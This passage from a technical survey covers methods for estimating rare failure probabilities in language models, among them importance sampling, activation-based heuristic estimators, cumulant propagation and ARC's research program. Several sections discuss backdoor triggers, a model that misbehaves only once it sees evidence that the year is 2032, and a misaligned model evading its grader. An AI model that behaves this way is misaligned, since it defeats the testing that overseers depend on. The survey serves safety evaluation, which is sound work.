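Tuning also favoured the importance sampling methods. Wu and Hilton's search for the best temperature used 900 ITGIS estimates per setting, or about 59 million model calls. This is more than three times as many calls as ITGIS used on the actual targets, and none of them count towards the budget. Wu and Hilton tuned the temperature on all eight input distributions, so the four held-out distributions tested the design of the methods but not the choice of temperature.

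They did not tune any QLD setting in this way, but the Alignment Research Center notes that they tried several ways of choosing the direction along which QLD splits the activations before settling on the shortest accepting vector. The code for finding that vector also contained the bug that Parulekar and Liu later fixed, so the scores in the table slightly understate how well QLD can perform.

Hilton says that the team put a lot of effort into the sampling methods, even though it was mainly interested in heuristic estimators. The importance sampling methods were therefore not weak baselines, though they weren't the strongest available. The Alignment Research Center mentions twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which builds sequences token by token and repeatedly copies the partial sequences that look most likely to end in the target. The team did not implement it. According to the summary, such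 methods might have beaten ITGIS and MHIS, which would have widened the gap to QLD.

The result also doesn't show that methods that look inside the network are worse in general. Hilton calls importance sampling "black-box" and QLD "white-box", meaning that QLD uses the model's internals, but he concedes that the division is somewhat arbitrary. ITGIS and MHIS compute gradients through every layer of the model, whereas QLD uses only the activation at the last step. Hilton hopes that later methods will make much more use of earlier layers.

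### Limits of the benchmark

The tokens in real prompts are not independent. In a string of random English words, no word makes the next one more likely, so most of the patterns that a language model learns go unused. Independence also favours importance sampling. If the inputs were text from a generative model, the sampling methods would have to be adapted, but QLD and GLD could run unchanged, as the Alignment Research Center notes, because they need only a sample of activations. This experiment does not show whether the ranking of the methods would be the same for such inputs.

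The failures are also much simpler than real ones. A developer worried about a single token could block it with a filter, as the Alignment Research Center points out. Dangerous behaviour is more likely to involve a long response, or a plan that a model carries out over many steps. The single-token task also suits all four methods because the target token has a logit, and there is no equivalent number for a failure such as giving usable instructions for a weapon. ITGIS and MHIS use the logit to find inputs that are closer to a failure, while QLD and GLD use it to describe the failure in terms of one activation.

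The models are tiny by current standards, with at most four layers and activations of 512 numbers. Parulekar and Liu, who used the same models, say nobody has tested whether their findings hold at modern scale, and nobody has tested the 2024 scores at that scale either. ITGIS and QLD both lost accuracy with each increase in model size, but three small models are too few to extrapolate from.

The range of probabilities is limited too. Even the rarest targets have probabilities about 100,000 times higher than the 10⁻¹⁴ that a heavily used system might require. Extending the benchmark that far by brute force would take about 100,000 times as many reference runs. At such probabilities, the search could find no failing inputs at all, and ITGIS and MHIS would then return zero for every target.

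## When heuristic estimators lose and when they can win

Importance sampling did well on small transformers partly because it could follow the gradient of the target logit to failing inputs. Heuristic estimators have a better chance of outperforming it when no search can reach the failures, but only if their assumptions hold in the tail.

### Failures that a gradient can find

When a search works, a heuristic estimator has to be very accurate to compete with it. In the earlier example, a model fails only if all eight tokens are A, and each token is A with probability 0.1. Importance sampling estimates the failure probability, P = 10⁻⁸, with an error of about 6%. If each A raises the logit gap by the same amount, and the gap reaches zero at eight A's, the gradient alone shows that the search should favour A.

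GLD does far worse on the same model. The number of As in an input has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.85, so eight As are about 8.5 standard deviations above the mean. A normal curve gives this a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷, almost a billion times too low.

A better heuristic estimator could work out from the model's weights that failure requires eight As, multiply the token probabilities, and get exactly 10⁻⁸. But this would improve only slightly on an error of 6%, and importance sampling doesn't require anyone to understand the model.

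### Dependence that appears only in the tail

*Competing with sampling* (2025), a post on the research plans of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains a smaller version of Xu's catastrophe detector. This version fires only if three independent conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, so P is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three rates separately takes about 3 million samples.

Even a very weak dependence between the conditions can make this estimate far too low. Suppose one input in a billion contains a phrase that makes all three conditions hold at once. Each condition still holds for one input in a million, and the correlation between any two is only 0.001, but P is now 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Three million samples would almost certainly not include the phrase. Naive sampling would need about a billion to find it, so checking the independence assumption this way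 takes as many samples as observing the failure itself.

A search limited to inputs that meet the first condition could do better, because one in 1,000 of them also meets the other two. A tester who can generate such inputs efficiently would expect to find a failure after checking about 1,000.

### Mechanisms missing from the sample

GLD and QLD both miss a trigger phrase that is too rare to affect their samples. Suppose activations are zero along one direction unless a certain phrase appears, and the phrase appears in one input in ten million. More than 99% of samples of 65,536 inputs will have no variation in that direction, and neither will a distribution fitted to them. QLD's 4.3 billion synthetic activations will then all be zero in that direction too, so they can't reveal a failure that depends on it.

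Importance sampling might still find the phrase if parts of it raise the target logit. If only the complete phrase has any effect, the gradient is unlikely to help. An estimator that works from the weights might still find the phrase in that case, because the weights that respond to it exist whether or not it appears in the sample.

### Bias that more computing cannot remove

A larger budget reduces sampling noise but not the error from a false assumption, which is why QLD's accuracy levelled off. If a heuristic estimator has a relative bias b, naive sampling becomes more accurate after about 1/(b²P) samples. If the estimate is half the true value and P = 10⁻⁷, this is 40 million samples. Importance sampling with a good proposal needs far fewer. In the eight-token example, it overtakes an estimator with the same bias after about 1,000 samples.

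A heuristic estimator can avoid being overtaken only if it can improve its assumptions as its budget grows. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that such an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD overestimates, which is a defect by this standard because errors that are usually in the same direction are partly predictable. Correcting the overestimation would require reference probabilities or a better model of how the activations depend on one another.

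### A hash function defeats search

Wu and Hilton give a theoretical case in which importance sampling fails but a heuristic estimate is easy. The model in this case outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. The hash is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash.

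Suppose a failure is any output that begins with 100 zero bits. Finding one by trial and error would take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰, attempts. Inputs that almost produce a failure don't help find one, because changing one character of the input changes about half the output bits. Importance sampling would therefore almost certainly estimate the failure probability as zero.

Treating the bits as independent, fair coin tosses gives P = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. Instead of assuming fairness, the estimator could measure how often each of the first 100 bits is zero in 65,536 outputs and multiply the frequencies. Each frequency would have a relative error of about 0.4%, and their product about 4%.

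This estimate assumes that SHA-256 behaves like a random function. Nobody has proved this, so the calculation relies on the absence of any known pattern. The input distribution must also contain far more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. If it contains only a million, almost certainly none of them is a failure, and P is exactly zero.

The estimate can also be badly wrong if somebody chose the target hash deliberately. Suppose an attacker picks a secret phrase, stores its hash in the model, and makes the model misbehave whenever the hash of an input matches it. Treating the hash as random gives a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷. But if one user in ten million types the phrase, P is 10⁻⁷. Neither a gradient search nor the coin-toss calculation would reveal the problem, but naive sampling would find it after about ten million inputs.

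### A cue that no tester can produce

In his 2025 talk, Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until its input contains convincing evidence that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect other inconsistencies, such as an unlikely president. Importance sampling would need at least one fake input that the model doesn't detect.

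Hilton suggests randomising the details that the tester can't get right, such as the president's name, so that some possible inputs would be convincing. An estimator could then search the network for the parts that check these details. Suppose it finds three neurons that each check one detail, and the model misbehaves only if all three fire. If each fires on one input in 1,000 and they are independent, the estimate is 10⁻⁹, even if nobody has seen them fire together.

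The heuristic estimators in the transformer experiments would probably miss this. GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS use only logits or activations from the end of the network. If the three neurons affect those values only when all three fire, ordinary inputs give the estimators nothing to extrapolate from. An estimator would have to derive the connection from the weights, and Hilton acknowledges that his team has not shown how to do this in realistic transformers.

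The connection may also be hard to recognise. Hilton compares the problem to detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has built into a network. There may be no efficient way to tell whether a network contains one, so the estimator might need "advice" that points out the relevant structure. An example with three clearly labelled neurons already provides most of that advice.

Even a perfect estimator's result depends on the input distribution. If none of the randomised inputs would trigger the misbehaviour, the correct estimate of P is zero for that distribution, even though the model will misbehave in 2032. Hilton suggests that a tester might be able to define a distribution that they can't sample from, such as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. QLD could not use such a distribution because it needs sampled activations, but an estimator that works from a description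 of the inputs might.

### Propagating cumulants through a network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. (Gabriel Wu, who worked with Hilton on the transformer experiments, is a different person.) They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simpler than transformers. Each layer multiplies a vector by a weight matrix, then applies an activation function to every number in the result. The main experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random and untrained, and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution.

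The method, cumulant propagation, summarises the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from normal, and they are all zero for a normal distribution. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a maximum order K:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input. Every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
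2. At each weight matrix W, calculate how the matrix changes the cumulants. Means μ become Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. At each activation function, approximate the new cumulants with the first few terms of a series.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, and report the mean at the output.

All the approximation comes from step 3. With K = 2, the algorithm treats the numbers entering the ReLUs as jointly normal. Suppose two of them have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. After the ReLU, each has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and the algorithm approximates their covariance as ρ/4, dropping the next term in the series, ρ²/(4π). In a random network of width m, correlations are typically around 1/√m, or about 0.06 at width 256, so the dropped term is about 2% of the one the algorithm keeps.

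Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more compute. For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error shrinks like 1/mᴷ as the network's width m grows. The fastest version of the algorithm can reach a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to m/ε², while naive sampling takes time proportional to m²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for random networks with polynomial activation functions, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/m².

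Cumulant propagation was compared with naive sampling on ReLU networks of width 256, using the same number of floating-point operations for each. With two hidden layers, cumulant propagation had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling. With four, its error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, it did worse than sampling when K reached 4. Its error grows with depth, while that of sampling does not. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimates worse.

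The advantage was generally smaller when measured in running time than in operation counts, because the code performed some operations inefficiently. Wu and colleagues expect a better implementation to close most of this gap.

### Rare events in random networks

To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They used networks with four hidden layers and set K to 3, at which the method took about as much computation as 5,695 naive samples.

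With this many samples, naive sampling has a relative error above 100% for probabilities below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 5,695), so always answering zero would be more accurate. Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and still outperformed every baseline down to nearly 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. For rarer events, no method was much better than answering zero.

The baselines were naive sampling, always answering zero, and two methods that extrapolated from samples. One fitted a normal curve to the threshold function's input, much as GLD does with the logit gap. The other also used the third cumulant and was more accurate. Cumulant propagation beat both, so computing the third cumulant from the weights worked better than measuring it from samples.

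Importance sampling was not among the baselines, so the experiment doesn't show whether cumulant propagation would beat it. The task looks well suited to importance sampling because the inputs are continuous and the gradient of the number entering the threshold function shows how to change an input to increase that number. Webb and colleagues used a similar search to find rare failures in image classifiers.

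Untrained networks with normal inputs also suit cumulant propagation. Each number entering a ReLU is a sum of 256 terms with independent random weights. By the central limit theorem, its distribution is close to normal, and its higher-order cumulants shrink as the network gets wider. The cumulants of the inputs are known exactly, so the calculation starts without error.

Training can remove these advantages by producing a network that responds to specific combinations of features. Suppose each of eight features is on half the time and any seven are independent, but the number that are on is always odd, so the eight are never all on together. But every cumulant up to order seven is the same as if all eight were independent, so an estimator with K = 3 would put the probability that all eight are on at 1/256.

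ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, because the largest cumulants may be of high order. Real prompts are also difficult because there is no formula for their distribution. Wu and colleagues list trained networks and real data as open problems.

### The matching sampling principle

These experiments are part of a larger project at ARC. Hilton describes a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, some "mechanistic" algorithm can estimate it at least as well.

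ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic algorithm must deduce its estimate from the structure of the network and must never assume that unchecked inputs resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose a network has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, and a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The algorithm then checks 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average at 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would estimate it at 100/2¹⁰⁰ unless it also had an explanation of why the output is always 1.

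ARC argues that a pattern too strong to be a coincidence must have a structural cause, which an algorithm could use. In one of its examples, a circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.49, where a simple argument predicts 0.5. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. But if the output depends on only ten of the bits, an algorithm given this information can check all 1,024 combinations and find the exact average.

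In the formal version, the algorithm receives the network and an explanation of its structure. It may take as long as n runs of the network, and its squared error must be no larger than that of naive sampling with n samples. ARC also requires it to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer. A more practical version adds a second program that builds the explanation during training and uses about as much compute as the training itself.

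For a failure with small probability P, matching the accuracy of naive sampling is a very weak requirement. With n samples, the expected squared error of naive sampling is about P/n. An algorithm that always outputs zero has a squared error of P², which is smaller whenever P is below 1/n. It therefore meets the requirement without providing any information about the failure.

ARC expects an algorithm that could match sampling on every network would far outperform sampling on trained networks, because they contain so much structure. Hilton says the strongest versions of the conjecture also require the algorithm to beat importance sampling, and he acknowledges that the transformer experiments have not achieved this.

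### Training against an estimate

Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, because only the failing inputs in the sample contribute to the estimate. If the sample contains none, the estimate is zero and training has nothing to correct.

A heuristic estimate can be positive even when nobody has found a failing input, so Wu and Hilton argue that it could offer new ways to make failures rarer. In the 2032 example, the estimate of 10⁻⁹ depends on the weights that connect the three neurons to the bad behaviour. Training could weaken those weights without anyone having to produce a convincing fake.

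A related technique, latent adversarial training, changes a model's activations until the model misbehaves, then trains the model to behave well despite such changes. It also avoids searching for failing inputs. The Alignment Research Center compares it to sampling from a simple model of the activations, one that adds random noise to ordinary activations.

Wu and colleagues tested training against a heuristic estimate in a small experiment. They trained a random network of width 8 to imitate another of width 16, using cumulant propagation to estimate the average difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computing. They suggest that one reason may be that random errors in ordinary training partly cancel out over many steps, while the bias of a heuristic estimate can keep pushing in the same direction. The experiment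 measured average performance, so it did not show whether such training can remove a rare failure.

The larger risk is that training lowers the estimate without lowering P. In the earlier example, the logit gap has a mean of −14 and a standard deviation of 2, and one input in a million contains a phrase that triggers the failure. GLD's estimate is 1.3 × 10⁻¹². If training moves the mean to −16 but leaves the response to the phrase unchanged, the estimate falls by a factor of about 2,000, to 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, while P stays at 10⁻⁶.

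Adversarial training has a similar weakness. Wu and Hilton note that its protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to others. A low importance sampling estimate after training may therefore mean only that the proposal rarely samples the remaining failures. But each input that adversarial training corrects was a real failure, whereas a model's heuristic estimate can fall substantially without any failure being fixed.

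In a later ARC post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer writes that the plan needs an "adversarially robust estimator", one that stays accurate while training pushes its estimate down. He warns that this may be impossible for an estimator that sees only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

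Winer proposes monitoring training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. An estimator could then use this record as advice. However, he says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and turning it into advice.

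## Importance sampling over full responses to a fixed prompt

When the prompt is fixed and the response is random, p is the language model itself, with its usual sampling settings. The proposal q is a second language model that uses the same tokens. A model writes one token at a time, so the importance weight of a response y with L tokens is a product of L ratios:

w(y) = p(y)/q(y) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t) / q(y_t | y_<t), for t = 1, …, L.

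Here y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Running each model once over the finished response gives all the ratios. This requires access to the original model's next-token probabilities, which its developer has but most customers don't.

### Small mismatches add up

A product of many ratios can be very large or very small even if each ratio is close to 1. If p gives every token 5% less probability than q does, the weight of a 200-token response is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. Such a small weight is harmless if all failures have similar weights, but responses whose ratios differ slightly at every token can have very different weights.

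The ideal proposal q*, which is p conditioned on failure, also generates one token at a time. Let g be the probability of failure when p continues a given partial response. At each step, q* multiplies each token's probability under p by the factor by which that token changes g. If a token doubles the chance of failure, q* makes it twice as likely as p does. However, g equals P before the first token, so computing g would already give the probability we want to estimate. Yang and colleagues point out that an exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses.

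Practical proposals only approximate q*, and the KL divergence D between the two is the sum of the expected mismatches at each token. With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. A mismatch of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens adds up to 10 nats. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the tester then needs about e¹⁰, or 22,000, samples. The table applies the rule to other lengths:

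| Mismatch per token | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 2 | 7 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 nats | 12 | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.1 nats | 150 | 5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

A proposal with a mismatch of 10 nats needs about 22,000 samples, while naive sampling needs about 1/P. The proposal is therefore worse than naive sampling at P = 10⁻⁴, but it needs about 45 times fewer samples at P = 10⁻⁶ and about 45,000 times fewer at P = 10⁻⁹.

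Even 22,000 samples may be too few, because the rule assumes that log(q*(y)/q(y)) varies little between failures, and over many tokens it can vary widely. If this log ratio follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 nats, its standard deviation must be about 4.5 nats, and a typical estimate from 22,000 samples is less than half the true value.

The mismatch doesn't have to grow steadily, though. If the first few tokens determine whether a response will be harmful, p is already close to q* for the rest of the response. A proposal can then change the distribution of only those first tokens and sample the rest from p.

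### Altered copies of the model as proposals

Angell and colleagues use altered copies of the target model that give harmful responses more often. A stronger alteration produces more failures, but it also moves the copy further from the original, which makes the weights more variable. To limit this variability, they can mix the copy's next-token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after a set number of tokens. Each token after the switch has a probability ratio of 1, so the weight depends only on the tokens before it.

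The cross-entropy method sets the strength of the alteration, the mixture and the handover point, using 10% of the requests. The resulting proposal is used for all 313 harmful requests. The method relies on failures in a pilot sample, so it cannot set these parameters if the pilot contains none.

The experiment covered five models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 weighted samples with a reference probability from 10,000 naive samples. They report that importance sampling matched the references with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. Importance sampling reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of samples, because each weighted sample involves two models.

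They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

The references are too imprecise to confirm estimates much below 10⁻³. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a reference of 10⁻³, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The lowest nonzero reference is 10⁻⁴, from a single harmful response. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a reference of zero from the accuracy comparison. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ therefore enters the comparison only if naive sampling finds a harmful response, which makes its reference at least ten times too high. The comparison also omits any request for which importance sampling gave a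 large estimate but naive sampling found no harmful responses.

Some published estimates are far below this range. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹². Markov's inequality gives a lower bound of 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ at 95% confidence, but nothing rules out a much higher value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request is exactly zero, while the estimate for the most harmful of 25 rewordings is 0.14. The difference could be real, or the proposal could have missed the ways Qwen answers the original wording.

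The high estimates are better supported. Angell and colleagues drew 100 naive samples for each of 100 requests, first with the original wording and then with the rewording that had the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Importance sampling therefore correctly identified many wordings much riskier than the originals.

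### Keeping a proposal from becoming too narrow

A proposal can produce plenty of failures and still suffer from under-coverage. Yang and colleagues separate the two issues. If r is the share of the proposal's responses that fail, the squared relative error from n samples is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how much the mix of failures under q differs from the mix under p. It is zero if q makes every failing response more likely by the same factor. With r = 0.5, χ² = 0 and 128 samples, the relative error is about 9%. With χ² = 100, it is about 125%, although half the samples are still failures.

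Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model in small steps. The training objective rewards a smooth score that tends to rise as the rare event becomes more likely, and penalises moving away from the original model. The score guides training even before any failure has appeared, so unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, this one needs no examples of failure to begin.

Yang and colleagues penalise KL(q ‖ p) rather than χ² directly. The largest contributions to χ² come from failures that q almost never produces, and these are missing from the training samples. KL(q ‖ p) is large when q puts too much probability on a few responses, which do appear in the samples. The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens at every position, so even responses that don't fail contribute to it.

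If the penalty is too weak, the copy settles on a few easily found failures and the estimates are far too low. If it is too strong, many batches contain no failures. Iterative Unalignment adjusts the strength during training, raising it when the effective sample size falls below a target. It calculates the effective sample size from the weights of all responses until failures make up a tenth of a batch, and from the weights of failures alone after that.

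None of this can recover a kind of failure that the score doesn't cover. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scores that cover too much rather than too little. Suppose an AI agent fails by gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data. A score for the delete command alone would also favour attempts without the permissions, which would waste some samples. A score for one particular route to the permissions would leave out the other routes, and the estimate could be far too low without any sign of the error in the weights.

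### Verified estimates down to 10⁻⁹

To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could measure with another method. In most of the 319 events, a chosen token appears in a continuation of "Once upon a time" that is 10 to 50 tokens long. For these, they drew ordinary responses and added up the probability of the chosen token at each position until it first appeared. The expected value of this sum is exactly P, and every response contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, with probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the reference probabilities had a relative error of about 1%.

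The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For GPT-2 Small, the table shows the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. The last column also accounts for training the proposal. Each of the first two rows is an average over ten tokens.

| Event | P | Naive samples | Weighted samples | Saving in computing |
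|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| One token, within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in this order | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| "the", "was", "people" in this order | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 29,000 | 256 | 0.4 times |

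Training a proposal for a single token uses 38,400 responses, far more than the estimate itself, so the method saves responses only when the event is rare. In the last row, it uses more responses than naive sampling. Coverage becomes harder as the number of ways to fail increases. In the rows with three words, allowing any order makes the event three times as likely, yet the estimator needs more than three times as many samples. The savings were generally smaller on Gemma-2, so it is hard to predict how well the method would work on a current chatbot.

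These are the rarest verified probabilities for sampled responses in this line of research, but the comparison overstates the value of importance sampling in one respect. For single tokens, the method that produced the reference probabilities needs no proposal and works for every token in the vocabulary at once, so a tester who wanted these probabilities would use it instead. Iterative Unalignment is meant for failures with no such alternative, but Yang and colleagues did not test it on responses that a grader judges to be harmful. Such failures also lack an obvious smooth score to train on.

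### Sampling in stages without a new model

Another approach spends more of the budget on partial responses that seem to be heading towards failure. In Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, the guide is a learned "twist function" ψ, which approximates g, the probability that a partial response will end in failure. The method works on a set of K partial responses:

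1. Extend each partial response by one token drawn from a proposal, which can be the original model.
2. Give it the weight p/q for the new token, multiplied by the ratio of ψ after the token to ψ before it.
3. Record the average of the K weights.
4. Draw K partial responses from the current set, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Promising ones may appear several times, and others disappear.
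5. Repeat until the responses are complete. In the last step, replace the new value of ψ with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The estimate of P is the product of the recorded averages. It is unbiased even if ψ is a poor guide, as long as ψ is never zero for a partial response that could still lead to failure. If ψ equals g and the proposal makes full use of it, the estimate is exact. If ψ is poor, the method can discard the partial responses that lead to failure, and then most estimates are too low and a few are much too high.

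Zhao and colleagues used the method to sample undesirable responses from a pretrained model, among other tasks. Yang and colleagues object that learning ψ for a yes-or-no failure requires examples of failing responses, which are hard to find when P is tiny. Zhao and colleagues also derive upper bounds, which would be valuable because ordinary importance sampling has none, but these too are hard to obtain because they require an exact draw from q*. Naive sampling provides one at its first failure, after about 1/P attempts.

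Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the original model, without learning a proposal or a twist function, and pause at set points to redistribute the budget. Suppose 1,000 partial responses each start with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look promising at the first pause. The method separates these ten from the other 990 and resamples each group to 500 members. The promising group still has a total weight of 0.01, so each member has a weight of 0.00002. If 25 of them end in failure, they add 25 × 0.00002 = 0.0005 to the estimate. Without the redistribution, the ten promising responses would have produced an average of 0.5 failures.

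Liu and colleagues group partial responses by the model's internal activations, which can indicate early on whether a response will be unsafe. The estimate is unbiased however they choose the groups, so Markov's inequality gives a lower bound on P, as it does for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Grouping partial responses with similar values of g reduces the variance. Liu and colleagues report that their method is more efficient and reliable than naive sampling on safety tasks with small and large models.

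With the weighted ensemble, a tester can also change the definition of failure and reuse the same responses. A proposal trained for one definition may give almost no probability to failures under another. The weighted ensemble still includes the other groups, so its estimate remains unbiased under the new definition, though it may be noisy.

Because the method samples only from the original model, it works best when a response approaches failure through several moderately unlikely steps. If failure depends on a single token with probability 10⁻⁶, none of 1,000 partial responses will probably contain it, so there is nothing promising to copy. A proposal can instead make that token more likely. Copying also reduces variety, since the 500 promising responses in the example share only ten beginnings.

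### A random walk over responses

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from statistical physics. Like MHIS, it takes a random walk through a distribution tilted towards the rare event, but the walk moves between responses instead of prompts. Each step cuts the current response at a random point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. If the new ending comes from the original model, the model's probabilities cancel from the acceptance ratio, which then depends only on the change in a score and a correction for length.

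Dorman and colleagues run several walks with different amounts of tilt, from almost none to very strong. Each tilted distribution has an unknown normalizing constant, and they estimate these constants jointly from all the samples. This works if neighbouring walks overlap enough to link the common responses to the rare ones. As with MHIS, the final estimate isn't exactly unbiased, so Markov's inequality doesn't apply.

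They tested the method on TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They estimated how often it writes something very difficult to read, according to a standard readability formula, and how often it produces responses with an extremely high or low probability. Readability and probability both change gradually from one response to the next, so the walk can move towards extreme values in small steps.

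The walk has less to guide it when the target is a rare token. Yang and colleagues ran the method on their token events with 38% more computing than Iterative Unalignment used, counting that method's training. It gave accurate estimates for moderately rare tokens but found no examples of tokens with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, and a different score or a longer run might have done better. Still, the result fits how the walk works, because a new ending drawn from a slightly different starting point is unlikely to contain a token the model almost never uses.

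### Reweighting compared with extrapolation

Sampling from an altered model also allows a heuristic estimate, which extrapolates the failure rate to the original model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) compute both the importance sampling estimate and the heuristic one from the same responses in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*.

In their main example, Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code for comparing two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal information about the secret. Two thousand responses typically contain no failures, so they use a series of altered models, controlled by a single number α, in which the failure becomes steadily more common. They choose one by measuring how far each has moved from the original, which doesn't require labelling any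 responses. Of 1,024 responses from the chosen model, 124 failed, or about 12%.

Importance sampling reweights those 124 failures. Extrapolation requires the failure rate and the slope of its logarithm with respect to α. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so this slope is a weighted average of the slopes of their log probabilities. ALE estimates the average from the 124 failures and uses it to extend a straight line to the original model.

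The slope has to be accurate because the natural logarithm of the failure rate falls by 9.4 between 12% and 10⁻⁵. A slope that is 10% off changes the final estimate by a factor of 2.6, and any bend in the true curve adds to the error.

Whether reweighting or extrapolation is more accurate depends on how varied the failures are. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, where failures take a single form. For longer function bodies, failures take several forms, and the altered model doesn't always reproduce all of them. Reweighting then sometimes had large errors, as expected from under-coverage. Extrapolation avoided these errors as long as the altered model's failure rate was not already levelling off.

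Across 41 test cases, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 labelled responses, ALE could estimate probabilities down to about 10⁻⁵. But 300,000 direct samples contain only about three failures at that rate, so the direct measurements used to check ALE are imprecise there. The paper is a preprint and discloses heavy use of AI tools, which isn't evidence of a mistake but is a further reason to wait for independent replication before relying on the method. ALE also applies only when the tester has two versions of a model and the difference between them affects the failure in question.

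### When the grader makes more mistakes than the model

All these methods estimate how often a test C returns 1, and C is often another model's judgment. Angell and colleagues used a small fine-tuned model that gives each response one of five scores from 0 to 1, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. One response counted as harmful warned that making a fake passport is illegal, then described the general steps. Another grader might reasonably have scored it lower. For flattery and invented facts, a larger model scored each response from 0 to 100 on the trait and on coherence, and the response counted if both scores were at least 50. Liu and colleagues also define failure as a score above a threshold, typically from a learned evaluator.

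If the grader wrongly flags a share a of harmless responses and misses none of the harmful ones, the measured probability is

P + (1 − P) · a.

With P = 10⁻⁶ and a = 10⁻⁴, this is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. The result is 101 times the true value, and 99% of the flagged responses are harmless. To keep false positives to a tenth of the true failures, the false positive rate a would have to be below 10⁻⁷. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence would take 30 million harmless responses with no false positives.

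Missed failures distort the estimate less, since a grader that misses half of them at random only halves it. The effect is worse if the grader always misses a certain kind of failure. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that its grader doesn't detect.

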